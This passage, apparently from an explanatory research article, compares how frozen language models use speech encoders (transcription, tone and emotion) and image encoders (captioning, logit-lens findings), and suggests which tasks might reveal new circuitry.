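The encoder probably did more than supply a label. In another version, a separate classifier identified the style with 80.8% accuracy, and its label appeared as text before the audio tokens. The emotion rating rose only from 5.6 to 5.8. The training responses came from a prompt that instructed Llama to respond to the stated emotion, so the encoder may have learned to convey that instruction along with the emotion.

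Later systems also keep the language model frozen. *Dual Information Speech Language Models for Emotional Conversations* (2025) reports that such systems can use both words and tone if training separates the two kinds of information. Hong, Zhou and Feng, in *FreezeEmpath*, use a frozen language model in a spoken chatbot designed to respond with empathy.

### Speech compared with images

| | Images | Speech and other sound |
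|---|---|---|
| What a frozen language model can do | Caption common objects; harder tasks may need a projector trained for them | Transcribe speech almost as well as a tuned model; respond to tone after suitable encoder training |
| Closest words in the input vocabulary | Interpretable for 32% of image tokens on average | Related to up to about half of spoken words |
| Where the logit lens finds words | Mostly in late layers | From the early layers in one model trained on sound codes; from about layer 20 of 32 in Ultravox |
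| Content that is hard to use as text | Spatial relations and fine visual detail | Tone and emotion |

The vocabulary figures use different units and criteria, so they do not show how much closer speech is to text. But speech has a clear advantage in factual recall, because a spoken question about the Eiffel Tower names it, while a VLM must first recognise the tower in a photograph.

Tone of voice, like the content of a picture, can be only partly described in text. Text has words for "sarcastic" and "to the left of", so a frozen language model can use these ideas if the encoder supplies them in a suitable form. But the words don't specify exactly how a voice rises or how far apart two objects are. A task that depends on such details, and that a frozen model still fails after extensive encoder training, would be a better place to look for new circuitry than speech recognition or captioning.
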